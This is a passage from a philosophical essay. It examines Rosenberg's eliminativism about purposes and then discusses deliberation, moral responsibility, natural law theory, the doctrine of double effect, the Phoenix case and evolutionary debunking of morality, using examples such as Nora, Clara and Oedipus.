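Nora's knowledge of the road to her father's house may well work like this. But her decision also depended on facts that are not about places, such as her father's hatred of having strangers wash him and her promise to her mother that she would look after him. HM's case is some evidence that the hippocampus matters for facts like these too, so extending the findings to people has some support. Still, Rosenberg cites no case in which researchers predicted a decision like Nora's by recording such cells. The rat was also choosing between paths that an experimenter had laid out, whereas Nora had to think of her options herself.

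Researchers also have not shown that they can do without everyday psychology in the human case. Rosenberg stresses that the rat's cells do not physically resemble the space they respond to. So researchers can presumably learn which cells go with which place only by watching the rat move. Someone looking for the firing pattern that goes with deciding to leave a job would first have to find people who had decided to leave one, most obviously by asking them.

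A reductionist may even welcome the findings about rats. Information about where the paths lead combines with a record of past rewards to determine what the rat does, much as beliefs and desires are supposed to. Rosenberg objects that a belief and a desire are supposed to combine because the *content* of one is relevant to the content of the other, whereas neurons combine by the timing and strength of their firing. But these may be two descriptions of one process. Though a calculator works by moving electric charge, it still displays 12 because someone asked it to add 7 and 5.

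Content also explains why physically different signals can lead to the same decision, which is hard to explain by their physical properties. Suppose that, the day before Nora resigned, her aunt had offered to move in with Nora's father. Nora would have kept her job whether the offer came by telephone or by letter, or even in French if she understands it. The sounds and the ink have little in common physically, but they mean the same thing. An eliminativist has to explain why such different signals would all have led Nora to the same decision, presumably by tracing what she has learned since childhood. Rosenberg hopes that a Darwinian theory of language will one day explain this. Until it does, the meaning of the offer is the best explanation of why she would have changed her mind.

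### Whether deliberating commits Nora to reasons

David Enoch's argument starts from deliberation and does not depend on predicting anyone's behaviour. *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007) introduces it, and his later book, *Taking Morality Seriously*, develops it. Many philosophers think we may believe in electrons because our best explanations need them. Enoch thinks we may equally believe in whatever deliberation needs. Choosing a career, unlike picking one of a dozen identical cereal packets, involves looking for a good answer. When Nora asks herself what to do, she is looking for such an answer, which supposes that some things really are reasons.

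McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, break the argument into steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Nobody can reasonably opt out of deliberating.
2. Deliberating makes sense only if people trust the commitments that come with it.
3. If nobody can reasonably opt out of a project, and the project makes sense only if people trust a certain source of beliefs, they are justified in trusting that source.
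4. People who deliberate are committed to there being reasons that do not depend on anyone's psychology and do not reduce to natural facts.
5. So people are justified in believing in such reasons, unless they have evidence against them.

Enoch's conclusion is about reasons, but one could adapt the argument to purposes, because Nora cannot ask what to do without assuming that she can act for the sake of something.

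Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, agrees that people cannot give up deliberating as they might give up golf, but thinks they can deliberate without the sort of reasons Enoch believes in. He imagines an activity called "schmeliberation", in which people judge their options only by what human beings happen to care about, such as love, security and country air. People can still schmeliberate well or badly, and someone who does it badly may end up in a job she hates.

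Enoch objects to such views because, when we deliberate, we know that our desires are *merely* our desires. Lenman answers that this does not make them arbitrary. A man with a brute urge to switch on radios has an arbitrary desire, but Albert's desire to switch on the radio to hear Bach's Mass in B minor is not arbitrary, because he has thought about what he enjoys, what else he could do with the hour, and what sort of life he wants.

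Lenman also says that schmeliberating feels exactly like deliberating, so the feeling cannot show that Enoch's reasons exist. This seems right. If Nora came to doubt that any reasons are independent of human desires, she would still love her father and lie awake. But Lenman's reply does not help Rosenberg, because people who schmeliberate care about things and try to get them, so they have purposes.

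A more general reply to Enoch is that a commitment may be false even if people cannot give it up. Perhaps deliberation needs only the *belief* that there are reasons. Nora, for example, assumes while she deliberates that she could keep her job. If her firm has secretly decided to close her office, she is wrong, but she can deliberate just as seriously. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, rejects Enoch's analogy between deliberation and explanation. If electrons are part of the correct explanation of something, they exist, whereas Nora's deliberating does not guarantee that what she assumes is true.

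McPherson and Plunkett make a related point with the example of Hallie, who believes against all the evidence that she sounds exactly like the singer Steve Perry. A demon tells her it will torture every sentient being if she stops believing this. Hallie now has an excellent practical reason to keep her belief but still no evidence that it is true. Similarly, needing to believe in reasons in order to deliberate could give us a practical reason for that belief without being evidence that reasons exist.

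Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to repair the argument by appealing to inquiry instead. She argues that creatures like us can inquire successfully only if we believe in such reasons. Eliminativists may find this harder to dismiss, since their case depends on the success of scientific inquiry. But success does not always require true beliefs, as Frederick's example of space flights planned with Newton's physics shows.

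The same reply works less well against the adapted argument about purposes. Nora can deliberate whether or not her office will stay open. But if she is deliberating, she is trying to settle what to do, and that is already a purpose. So an eliminativist cannot say that Nora deliberated for a month but was wrong to think she had purposes. He has to say that she never deliberated, and that something in her brain only made it seem so. Enoch's argument does not rule this out, because it assumes that people deliberate.

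## Who is responsible for what was done

People who choose and act also have to answer for what they do. Others may thank them or resent them, and a court may send them to prison. Klima argues that none of this would make sense if people had no ends. Any action has many results, as when someone pours a drink and also drives the air out of the glass. From there he reasons roughly as follows:

1. One of these results is the end of the act only because the agent intended it.
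2. If nobody intended anything, the end would be just one result among the others.
3. An act is voluntary because the agent does it for the sake of an end she has chosen.
4. So if nobody intended anything, voluntary acts would not differ from involuntary ones.
5. Moral and legal responsibility depend on that difference.
6. So if nobody intended anything, nobody would be responsible for anything.

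The story of Oedipus shows why intention matters when we judge responsibility. An oracle told him that he would kill his father and marry his mother, so he left home. On the road he killed a stranger in a quarrel, and he later married Jocasta, the widowed queen of Thebes. The stranger was his father and Jocasta was his mother. The wedding made him Jocasta's husband, as he wanted, and also his mother's husband, which he had tried to avoid. Only his intention separates these two results. We would judge a man who knowingly married his mother very differently, even if he said the same vows.

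This is a problem for eliminativists but not for reductionists, who agree that Oedipus intended one thing and not the other. Klima warns that a successful reduction of purposes would also reduce all talk of responsibility. That is probably true, but it would not make responsibility any less real, just as heat remained real after physicists reduced it to the motion of particles.

The fifth step is also too simple. Klima says that if your dog bites a passer-by, you are responsible and the dog is not, because you should have kept it on a leash. Yet the dog presumably meant to bite, and you did not mean it to. So an agent can have an end without being responsible, and can be responsible for a result she did not intend. (Thomists have a separate rule for harm that people foresee but do not intend.)

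### Force, fear and ignorance

Greek lawmakers distinguished kinds of killing before philosophers did. In Argumenta, Carlo Natali quotes an inscription of Draco's homicide law, which allowed ten members of a kinship group to let a killer back into the country if the judges found that he had acted unintentionally.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an act voluntary when its source is in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. An act is forced when its source is outside the agent and he contributes nothing to it, as when the wind carries a man off. Aristotle calls acts done from fear mixed. Nobody wants to throw cargo into the sea for its own sake, but a sensible captain will do it in a storm to save his crew. Aristotle thinks such acts are closer to voluntary, because the captain chooses them at the time. We may pardon someone who gives in to pressure that no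 human being could withstand, but Aristotle thinks a person should die rather than do certain things, such as killing his mother. He denies that pleasure forces anyone to act. People do everything for the sake of what is pleasant or noble, so if these forced them, every act would be forced.

Aquinas largely agrees. In his question on voluntary acts, on New Advent, he adds that force can move a person's limbs but not his will, since someone who is willing is not being forced. He also argues that strong desire makes an act more voluntary. A man who gives in to temptation now wants what he had resolved to avoid, whereas the captain still dislikes losing his cargo as he throws it overboard.

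Ignorance excuses only when it concerns the circumstances. Aristotle's examples include a woman who takes her son for an enemy and someone who gives a man a drink to save him and kills him instead. Not knowing that killing is wrong is no excuse. Aquinas divides ignorance of the circumstances by how it is related to what the person wants:

| Kind of ignorance | Example | Does it excuse? |
|---|---|---|
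| Antecedent: the person could not be expected to know, and would have acted differently if he had | An archer takes proper care but hits a passer-by he did not know was there | Yes |
| Concomitant: the person would have done the same if he had known | A hunter shoots what he takes for a stag, and it is an enemy he wanted to kill | No |
| Consequent: the person chose not to know, or neglected to find out | Someone avoids asking questions so that he will have an excuse | Not fully, and deliberate ignorance may make the act worse |

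Oedipus's ignorance excuses the killing and the marriage to different degrees. He knew that he was killing a man, but not that the man was his father. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), Aquinas considers someone who strikes his father without recognising him. That man is guilty of striking a person, because he knew enough to see that this was wrong, but he did not knowingly commit the graver wrong of striking his father. Oedipus's marriage would have been innocent if Jocasta had been who he thought she was, so his ignorance excuses him completely unless he should have found out. A Thomist might argue that he should have. In Sophocles' play, a drunk had told Oedipus that he was not his parents' real son, and after the oracle's warning he might have been wary of marrying a woman of his mother's age.

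A climber's wish to be rid of his companion might unnerve him until he lets go. Aristotle's two conditions for voluntary action do not quite exclude this case, because the cause is inside the climber and he knows what is happening. Aristotle can answer that the loosening of the climber's fingers was not in his power. Aquinas can say that the movement came from within the climber but was not for an end. Purposes therefore have some role in the account of responsibility. But Aquinas also says that the inner source of a voluntary act can have outside causes. His conditions for a voluntary act do not by themselves exclude determinism, although he thinks that choice is free.

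### Prisons like hospitals

Rosenberg accepts that nobody is responsible. According to Whereof One Can Speak's *A Guide to Reality, Part 15 (the End, or Maybe Not Quite)*, he rejects the idea that we should punish people because they deserve it. He thinks prisons should be like hospitals, treating criminals who can recover and isolating the others, as doctors isolate people with a dangerous infection. His reasons are practical, since he thinks there are no moral truths.

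Punishment and restraint would still affect behaviour. *Free will, the brain, and the law* (2011), a post on Why Evolution Is True by a biologist who does not go as far as Rosenberg, argues that prison is justified even without free will because it protects the public and its example may deter other people by acting on their brains. Some ancient penalties already worked this way. Aquinas reports that the lawgiver Pittacus punished drunks who assaulted people more severely than sober attackers because drunks do more harm, even though drunkenness might seem to earn some indulgence.

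Rosenberg expects people to go on blaming one another. In *the mad dog naturalist*, an interview with Marshall, he says that natural selection made us explain behaviour in terms of responsibility, praise and blame, and that we could not give up these notions in a million years. In *Alex Rosenberg*, an interview with Why Are We Here?, he says that knowing guilt and shame are adaptations does not weaken their hold, just as someone who learns why pain evolved still pulls her hand out of the fire.

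Rosenberg bases his case against desert on the absence of free will, so it does not require him to deny purposes, and denying them makes the case harder to state. A practical reason for reforming prisons is a reason to do it for some purpose, such as public safety, but on his view no prison governor has ever done anything for the sake of public safety. He also says that he favours human welfare. He can call all this a manner of speaking, but then he has to explain what he is recommending when he recommends a policy.

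Denying that people have purposes also removes the excuse of not having meant to do something. Someone who denies only desert can still distinguish a woman who meant to kill from one who did not, but an eliminativist must say that neither meant to do anything.

### Telling a murder from an accident

Suppose three people each hand a sick man a drink that kills him. Anna reads the label carefully, but the factory put it on the wrong bottle. Ben does not bother to read the label. Clara wants her uncle's money and knows she is giving him poison. All three make the same movements with the glass.

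An eliminativist could sort them by how dangerous they are. Anna is no more dangerous than anyone else, while Ben may well do something similar next month. Clara has no other rich uncle to kill, so she may be less likely than Ben to kill again. Staff who isolated people strictly by risk might keep Ben and release Clara. This would erase the distinction between murder and accident, since a murder would matter only as evidence of what the murderer might do next.

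Sorting people by whether threats can influence them works better. Aristotle noticed that legislators punish and reward as though to deter and encourage, and that nobody tries to persuade a person not to feel hot or hungry. The prospect of prison might have stopped Clara or made Ben read the label, but it would have made no difference to Anna. Sorting people this way fits the excuses we ordinarily accept fairly closely. But it does not explain why a court should not imprison an innocent person whom everybody believes to be guilty, since that would deter people just as well. Rosenberg cannot give the explanation most people would give, that she does not deserve it.

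The eliminativist also has to say which feature of Clara a threat would change. If the first bottle had been empty, she would have looked for another. If her uncle had moved to the next room, she would have carried the glass there. If someone had told Anna that the bottle contained poison, she would have poured it away, whereas Clara would have carried on. The eliminativist can describe this pattern without the word "purpose", but a reductionist will say that the pattern *is* a purpose, or a large part of one, because things directed at a result behave this way.

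The description also relies on meaning. Anna would have stopped at any warning she understood, just as Nora would have kept her job however her aunt's offer had reached her. Klima similarly thinks that someone who examines a brain cannot read a person's intentions from it, just as someone who examines the magnetic pattern on a hard drive learns nothing about its contents without the code. A reductionist may hope to discover the code, but an eliminativist thinks there is none.

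So the eliminativist has two options. He can sort people by the pattern in their behaviour, which brings back the reductionist's purposes under another name. Or he can use cruder evidence, such as criminal records, and accept that he will often class Ben with Clara or treat him as the worse of the two. The second option is consistent, but it does not replace the distinction between murder and accident.

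### Control and resentment

Other philosophers keep responsibility without appealing to final causes as a special kind of cause. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023) summarises the view of R. Jay Wallace, who thinks it is fair to blame people for a wrong act if they had the general ability to understand right and wrong and to regulate their behaviour accordingly. Good parents could give someone this ability even if every event has a determining cause.

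John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a more detailed theory of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They started from a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt invented. Suppose a schemer has secretly wired Clara's brain so that he can make her poison her uncle if she hesitates. She never hesitates, and he never interferes. She could not have avoided poisoning him, but she still seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on the process that actually led to the act, and they require two things of it:

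- The process must respond to reasons. It must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand, and there must be at least one possible situation in which a good reason would lead it to a different act.
- The process must be the agent's own. As she grew up, she must have come to see herself as a fair target of praise and blame for what it produces.

Clara meets both conditions, since she might have put the bottle down if a policeman had walked in. The climber does not, because his nerves would have loosened his grip whatever reason he had to hold on. The theory's conditions may still be too weak. Mele imagines a man so afraid of going outdoors that he misses his daughter's wedding, though he would leave the house if it were on fire. He responds to one reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding.

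The control that Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires involves acting for reasons, so an eliminativist cannot use their theory. A reductionist can, because the theory allows reasons to be ordinary causes. Palla thinks that people would lack the control that responsibility requires if physics could fully explain their actions. Fischer and Ravizza would answer that a person's control consists in how she would respond to reasons, and that she may respond in the right way even if every event in her brain has a physical explanation.

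P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* begins with the feelings people have when others treat them well or badly, such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness, which he called reactive attitudes. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Resentment responds to another person's ill will or indifference. We drop it when we learn that he slipped, and we mostly suspend it toward small children and people with severe mental illness. Strawson thought that learning that determinism is true would give us no reason to suspend it toward everyone, because we excuse people for something particular about them, and determinism would be equally true of all of us. He also doubted that people could give up these attitudes altogether.

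Tamler Sommers makes a related point in a reply to Rosenberg at the National Humanities Center. He loves his daughter, and a "love nihilist" who says the feeling evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes has not shown that he doesn't. He suggests that morality may similarly consist of judgements that grow out of feelings such as resentment and gratitude, and that an evolutionary explanation does not make it an illusion. But love requires only the feeling, whereas resentment includes a claim about someone else. If I resent a man for pushing me and then learn that another passenger had pushed him, my resentment was real but mistaken. Sommers has shown that resentment would still be real if science explained it, but not that anyone deserves it.

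### Purposes without desert

Derk Pereboom believes that people have intentions, deliberate and act for reasons. He still denies that anyone deserves blame simply for having done wrong, with no further benefit in view. He argues from four versions of a story in which a man called Plum kills another called White for selfish reasons. Plum weighs his reasons each time and would have responded to better ones. The versions differ only in what lies behind his reasoning:

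1. Neuroscientists adjust his brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason this way.
3. A strict upbringing made him reason this way.
4. Ordinary causes, going back to before his birth, determine how he reasons.

Most people would excuse Plum in the first version. Pereboom sees no difference between one version and the next that could make Plum blameworthy, so he concludes that Plum does not deserve blame in the fourth either. He thinks Plum would not be blameworthy if his choices happened by chance either, because he would not control them. Michael McKenna, who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism, argues that if we are confident that ordinary people are responsible in the fourth version, we may have reason to doubt our first impression of the manipulated Plum. It is hard to settle which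 end of the series to trust, but many people will feel less sure about desert after reading the four cases.

P. F. Strawson's son Galen also rejects desert. According to The Believer's *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, he thinks nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do, though it may be useful to hold people responsible. He argues that people act as they do because of how they are, so they would have to be responsible for how they are, and therefore for whatever made them that way, and so on without end. Aristotle considered a similar excuse, that a careless man is just that kind of man. He replied that people make themselves careless by living carelessly, just as someone who has thrown a stone cannot get it back but did not have to throw it. This reply works for a careless adult but is less convincing about the first careless things he did as a boy. At the National Humanities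 Center, McKenna objects that Strawson sets an impossible standard, since nothing could be the cause of itself, and prefers to start from the difference between people who can control their conduct and people who cannot.

If Pereboom or Galen Strawson is right, having a purpose is not enough to make someone deserve blame. Klima's example of the dog also suggests this. Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily, and Aquinas holds that praise and blame belong only to beings that understand their ends *as* ends and can deliberate about them. So believers in final causes also think that deserving praise or blame takes more than having a purpose. Plum would be no more responsible if his purpose were an irreducible kind of cause, because the neuroscientists could still have given it to him.

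Pereboom's view leaves the difference between Clara and Anna intact, since only Clara meant to kill, but it changes how Clara may be treated. In *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, Caruso develops the comparison with infectious disease to answer critics who say that people who deny free will cannot deal with crime. Restraining an offender may be justified because it protects others, just as quarantine may be justified even though the patient did nothing to deserve it. On this view, even wrongdoers without an excuse do not deserve punishment, as Caruso explains in *Rejecting Retributivism*.

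### Whether the cost is evidence

Klima's argument ends with a question about giving up moral and legal discourse: "and why should we?" Sommers (2005), in *Free Will Skepticism in Action*, says that the vast majority of philosophers are deeply pessimistic about denying free will and moral responsibility. The Believer's introduction to its interview adds that even people who recognise the force of Galen Strawson's arguments call his conclusion "unacceptable". But finding a conclusion unacceptable is no evidence that it is false, just as a patient's refusal to accept a diagnosis is no evidence of health. If the argument is just that life without responsibility would be bad, it gives us a reason only to hope that people have purposes, or to go on talking as if they did.

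As Argumenta explains, Kant thought that no evidence could establish freedom as a fact about the natural world. He believed in it for practical reasons, because he thought that moral deliberation and the fair attribution of responsibility require it. Someone could defend belief in purposes in the same way, but could not then claim to have refuted Rosenberg.

We may also lose less by giving up desert than Klima suggests. List, who thinks responsibility can be robustly defended against neuroscience, still sees independent reasons to reject retributive punishment. According to a 2020 post about him on Why Evolution Is True, Caruso thinks that even Daniel Dennett, a prominent defender of free will, rejects the kind of desert that Caruso denies. This surprised the blogger, who had heard Dennett insist that people are morally responsible. If philosophers who disagree about the word "responsibility"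 can agree this far about desert, then giving up desert need not mean giving up moral and legal discourse. We would lose more by accepting eliminativism, which also removes the difference between Clara and Anna.

Klima's argument would be stronger if it appealed to what we know rather than to what we would lose. He could say that we are surer that Clara did wrong and Anna did not than we are of any premise in Rosenberg's argument, so we should reject one of those premises. This is a reasonable way to argue, just as a mathematician who derives 1 = 2 is right to look for a mistake in the proof. But a jury has to find out whether Clara meant to poison her uncle before it can decide whether to blame her. If the jurors came to doubt that she had any purpose, they would lose their reason for blaming her, so their confidence in her guilt could not remove the doubt. Responsibility may therefore make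 it more important whether people have purposes, but it adds little to the evidence that they do.

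## What makes an act right or wrong

A jury that convicts Clara of poisoning her uncle assumes that poisoning him was wrong. Traditional natural lawyers think that human nature explains why it was wrong. This explanation requires their most ambitious claim, that a thing's form gives it ends whether or not anyone intends them. Rosenberg thinks there is nothing to explain, because no act is right or wrong. Other philosophers take positions in between and borrow from Aristotle to varying degrees.

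A small lie is a better test than murder, because nearly everyone condemns murder. Suppose Priya asks her friend Daniel whether he has posted her job application. He forgot, but he says yes. He posts it the next morning, it arrives in time, and she never finds out.

### From a tree's roots to a lie

In an essay for Public Discourse, Feser starts with a tree. To flourish, a tree has to sink its roots into the soil, grow healthy leaves and stay free of termites, and it needs these things because of what it is. A squirrel has to gather nuts and escape from predators. Feser thinks that human nature settles what is good for people in the same way. Oderberg (2010), in *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law*, supplies the theory behind such examples. Together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

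1. Everything has a form, or essence, which makes it the kind of thing it is. A human being is a rational animal.
2. A thing's form gives it characteristic activities. In a broad sense these are its function, and even a stone has one.
3. A living thing, unlike a stone, can do better or worse at its characteristic activities. It flourishes when it does them well.
4. So the human form settles what is good for human beings. Besides meeting their bodily needs, they need knowledge, social life, culture and religion.
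5. Human beings can understand these goods and choose to act for or against them. A choice that defeats a human good is morally bad.

Aquinas applied this way of thinking to lying. He argued that words are by nature signs of what a person thinks, so it is unnatural to use them to express what one does not think. On this view, Daniel uses his power of speech against its end when he says yes. Aquinas concluded that every lie is wrong, though he considered a lie told to help someone only a minor sin. He also held that people may keep the truth to themselves.

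The argument would be easier to accept if it rested only on the goods that lies damage. Lies usually leave people ignorant and make them trust one another less. But Priya only lacked a true belief about the post for one night, and a lie that sends a murderer to the wrong house protects a greater good than it damages. To condemn every lie, Aquinas needs the further claim that it is wrong to use a power against its end, even when nobody is worse off. Walking on one's hands is no counterexample, because it only uses the hands for something else. A better counterexample is an anaesthetist paralysing a patient's breathing muscles for an operation. She acts against what the muscles are for, and natural lawyers approve, because the parts of the body serve the whole person. They can reply that the patient is not *using* his muscles against their end, as a liar uses his speech. It is still unclear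 why a person may not also act against the end of speech when a lie would save someone's life.

### Is and ought

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers slide from saying what *is* the case to saying what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The argument about trees seems to do this, since it begins by describing what things are and ends by calling Daniel's lie bad.

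Oderberg answers that natural lawyers do not have to derive values from neutral facts, because the facts they start from are already evaluative. Someone who says a tree has rotten roots is describing it and also saying that something is wrong with it. In his view, an accurate description of living things has to include whether they are doing well or badly.

He seems right about the tree. But a carpenter who fells a healthy oak to make a table acts against the oak's good, and she does nothing wrong. So the fact that something is good for a kind of thing does not by itself give anyone a reason to promote it. Natural lawyers need to explain why the human good gives Daniel such a reason when the oak's good gives the carpenter none. They usually appeal to Aquinas's claim that people can want only what seems good to them. On this view, Daniel already wants whatever is really good for him, even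 if he is mistaken about what that is, so he has a reason to pursue it, just as a smoker who wants to be well has a reason to stop even if he does not believe it.

The theologian David Bentley Hart thinks this still falls short. He grants that the older natural law theory is coherent given its religious and metaphysical assumptions, but he doubts that anyone can prove moral conclusions from nature without them. In a 2013 column that Farrell Media quotes, he says that moral prescriptions would follow easily from facts about human needs if everyone presumed a "necessary moral analogy" between nature's purposes and what people should will, but that we do not live in such a world. In a later column, *Purpose and Function*, he describes the modern picture of nature, on which we can learn from facts about flourishing what generally works for a kind of creature, but not what any individual must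 do. He thinks it is obvious that nobody should torture babies, but he holds that conscience grasps this directly and that the imperative "resides nowhere within the ensemble of natural facts".

Feser replies in Public Discourse that traditional natural lawyers know final causes are controversial, which is why they defend them at such length. An argument can be good without convincing everyone, and Hart has not shown which step of any particular argument fails. This is a fair answer to the complaint that natural law arguments persuade nobody, but a weaker one to Hart's point about the imperative. Suppose Daniel agrees that honest people generally live better, just as non-smokers generally live longer. Some smokers live to ninety-five, and Daniel may think that he, too, is an exception. A natural lawyer has to show either that lying always harms the liar or that something besides his own flourishing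 binds him.

Oderberg takes the word "law" in "natural law" literally. He quotes Aquinas's definition of a law as a rational ordinance for the common good, which someone in charge of the community makes and makes known. He argues that the order in nature must come from a lawgiver outside it, though people can recognise natural purposes, and act well, without thinking about where those purposes come from. His argument for a lawgiver brings him closer to Hart than the tone of the quarrel suggests. Feser says that we can draw moral conclusions from human nature without mentioning God, just as chemists can explain chemical reactions without mentioning him. But moral conclusions, unlike chemical explanations, have to show what someone ought to do.

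### Goods that people know by acting for them

Some natural lawyers accept Hume's point and try to build a theory that does not derive an ought from an is. Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle developed this "new natural law" theory from the 1960s onwards. In a 1987 paper that Oderberg quotes, they say that the moral ought "cannot be derived from the is of theoretical truth".

They start from the reasons people have for acting. A woman may go to the library because she wants a book about whales, and want the book because she wants to know more about whales. It would be odd to ask what she wants the knowledge for. Knowledge is therefore a basic good, which means that it can explain an action without any further reason. The others on their list are life, practical reasonableness, work and play, friendship, aesthetic experience, religion and marriage. They think that no basic good is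 better than another, and that nobody may intentionally deprive a person of one. By that rule, Daniel's lie is wrong because he chose to keep Priya from knowing the truth.

Robert George, a defender of the theory, separates what makes these things good from how people know that they are good. He argues that they are good for us because human nature is as it is, but that we do not have to study human nature first to know this. This is believable, since people knew that health was worth having long before they knew how the body works.

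Oderberg objects that people's inclinations do not tell them which inclinations to trust. He gives the example of people who defend euthanasia on the ground that life is good only as long as it lets people pursue other goods, and who have consulted their inclinations too. Oderberg thinks they have the dependence backwards, because the other goods are worth pursuing only if life is good. It does not follow that life stops being good once the others are out of reach, and he thinks only a theory of how human goods fit together can reveal the mistake. He is right that their inference is invalid, but he has not shown that life is still good in that situation, which is what the two sides disagree about.

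In *Objects of Intention*, their 2012 critique of new natural law, O'Brien and Koons argue that if metaphysicians and physicists proved that nothing in the world has any end, there could be no moral knowledge, because there would be no real goods for people to aim at. They conclude that moral knowledge depends on facts about nature, even if nobody can derive it from them. This argument counts against Rosenberg, who thinks there are no ends. It is less of a problem for a reductionist, who agrees that people aim at things and only denies that their aims are a special kind of cause.

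### Harm that people foresee

The two schools of natural law also disagree about what a person's act *is*, and this matters because both of them think that some kinds of act are always wrong. They use the rule of double effect, which permits people to cause certain harms that they foresee but do not intend. A common version has three conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person does not intend the harm, either as an end or as a means to it.
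- The good at stake is serious enough to justify the harm.

The rule goes back to Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, where he says that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. Someone who fights off an attacker may intend to save her own life and not to kill him, provided she uses no more force than she needs. Similarly, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve his pain, knowing that it may shorten his life. Daniel cannot use the rule, because his answer could reassure Priya only if she believed something false. Her false belief was therefore his means, not a side effect.

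Applying the rule requires knowing what a person intends. Grisez, Finnis and Boyle say that the agent's own plan settles this. People intend what they aim at and the means they choose, under the descriptions that figure in their reasoning, and everything else is a side effect. O'Brien and Koons object that this excuses people too easily. Suppose Jones shoots Smith in the head at point-blank range, planning only to incapacitate him. Jones's plan would still have worked if Smith had miraculously survived. So on their account it seems that Jones did not intend to kill Smith, which is very hard to believe. Finnis made a similar objection to Grisez in 1973, before he came to agree with him. He said that by Grisez's test, someone contemplating suicide could claim to be choosing only a long spell of peace and quiet.

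O'Brien and Koons think that an act has a form of its own, which the agent cannot change by describing it differently. On Löwe's reading of Aquinas, an act's matter is the bodily movement and its form is an act of will. O'Brien and Koons accept something like this, but add that the movement already has a direction before anyone chooses it, much as a word has a meaning before anyone says it. They also hold that people intend whatever they normally know to be an essential part of what they are doing, even if it is no part of their plan. A result can be essential in this sense without being inevitable. Phineas Gage survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848, but someone who fired a rod through another person's head as a stunt would still intend to kill, because death is what normally happens.

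### The Phoenix case

Their hardest case happened at a Catholic hospital in Phoenix, Arizona. A pregnant woman had pulmonary arterial hypertension, a dangerous condition of the lungs and heart that the pregnancy was making worse. The hospital's ethicist, a religious sister, approved an abortion to reduce the risk to the woman's life. The sister lost her post, and the Church excommunicated her.

On the plan view, one can say that the doctors intended to end the pregnancy and not to kill the child. They did not need it to die and would have been delighted if it had somehow lived, whereas Clara's scheme would have failed if her uncle had survived. O'Brien and Koons accept that the doctors need not have reasoned in terms of "killing", but point out that the doctors knew a child at that stage cannot live outside the womb. As medicine now stands, they say, removing the child is a way of killing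 it, so the doctors intended its death and the rule of double effect does not excuse them.

They do allow a surgeon to remove a cancerous uterus from a pregnant woman. The operation treats a diseased organ, and the presence of a child is not part of what makes it that kind of operation. They also allow a surgeon to remove a fallopian tube in which an embryo has implanted, because the embryo could not have survived there and the tube was only delaying its death in an unnatural way.

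The embryo in the tube and the child in Phoenix both die because a surgeon removes them to save a woman's life. O'Brien and Koons distinguish them by whether the pregnancy was in its natural place and developing normally. That difference may matter morally, but it is a strange reason to think that one surgeon *intended* a death and the other did not. Their military examples are strange in the same way. They say that a pilot who drops a powerful bomb on a recruiting office intends to kill the civilians nearby, because such offices are normally in places where civilians live. But on their view, if an enemy put schools beside all its bases, a pilot who bombed a base would not intend to kill the children. Both pilots may know that civilians will die and wish that they would not.

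So the plan view has an implausible implication about Jones, and its critics have to accept one about the pilots. Christopher Tollefsen and Nigel Biggar discuss an easier case in Public Discourse, in which a sailor cuts loose a mast to save many people, knowing that his friend will die as a result. Hardly anyone thinks that he must intend his friend's death. The plan view implies that he need not, and so does O'Brien and Koons's account, since cutting a mast loose does not normally kill anyone. Natural lawyers have continued to argue about Phoenix. Jensen (2014), in *Causal Constraints on Intention*, holds that observable causes limit which description of an act a person can intend, and Lee (2022), in *The Strict and Broad Views of Intention Again*, defends the plan view against him.

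O'Brien and Koons also raise an objection that would apply even if the plan view were right about intention. A new natural lawyer can say that harming someone unintentionally may still be wrong, because the good at stake may not be serious enough to justify the harm. But that requires comparing goods, and the theory's defenders hold that no basic good is better than another. O'Brien and Koons imagine a scholar who ends a miserable but not dangerous pregnancy so that she can finish a book. They argue that new natural lawyers cannot say she gave up a greater good for a lesser one. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez had tried to meet this worry with the Golden Rule, under which people should ask what harms they would accept in the other person's place. But people answer that question by consulting their feelings, and O'Brien and Koons reply that feelings about harm are a reliable guide only for someone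 who is already morally decent.

Some philosophers reject double effect. Kershnar and Kelly, in *The Right-Based Criticism of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argue that if people have stringent moral rights, the rule is either false or unimportant in deciding which acts are permissible. *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* replies that such critics have separated the rule from the natural law theory that gives it its rationale. That may be true, but if so, the rule cannot independently support that theory.

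### Nice nihilism

Rosenberg thinks that all these disputes are about nothing. His essay for the National Humanities Center contains a short argument against morality, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly everyone, in every culture, accepts much the same core of moral principles.
2. These principles matter for survival and reproduction, so natural selection must have favoured them.
3. If the principles are also *correct*, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that selection happened to favour the correct ones. Something must explain the match.
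4. Selection did not favour them because they are correct, since it preserves beliefs that are useful, whether or not they are true.
5. They are not correct because selection favoured them, since it may also have favoured racist and patriarchal norms.
6. So they are not correct.

Rosenberg calls his position *nice* nihilism because he thinks evolution also made most people cooperative and fairly kind. He only hopes they will stay that way, since a changed environment might eventually favour less kind people. For now, most people would feel bad about lying to Priya, and Daniel probably does. Rosenberg also doesn't think that everything is permitted, since he regards "morally permissible" as nonsense too, according to The Secular Frontier's *Alex Rosenberg's 2012 Argument for Nihilism*.

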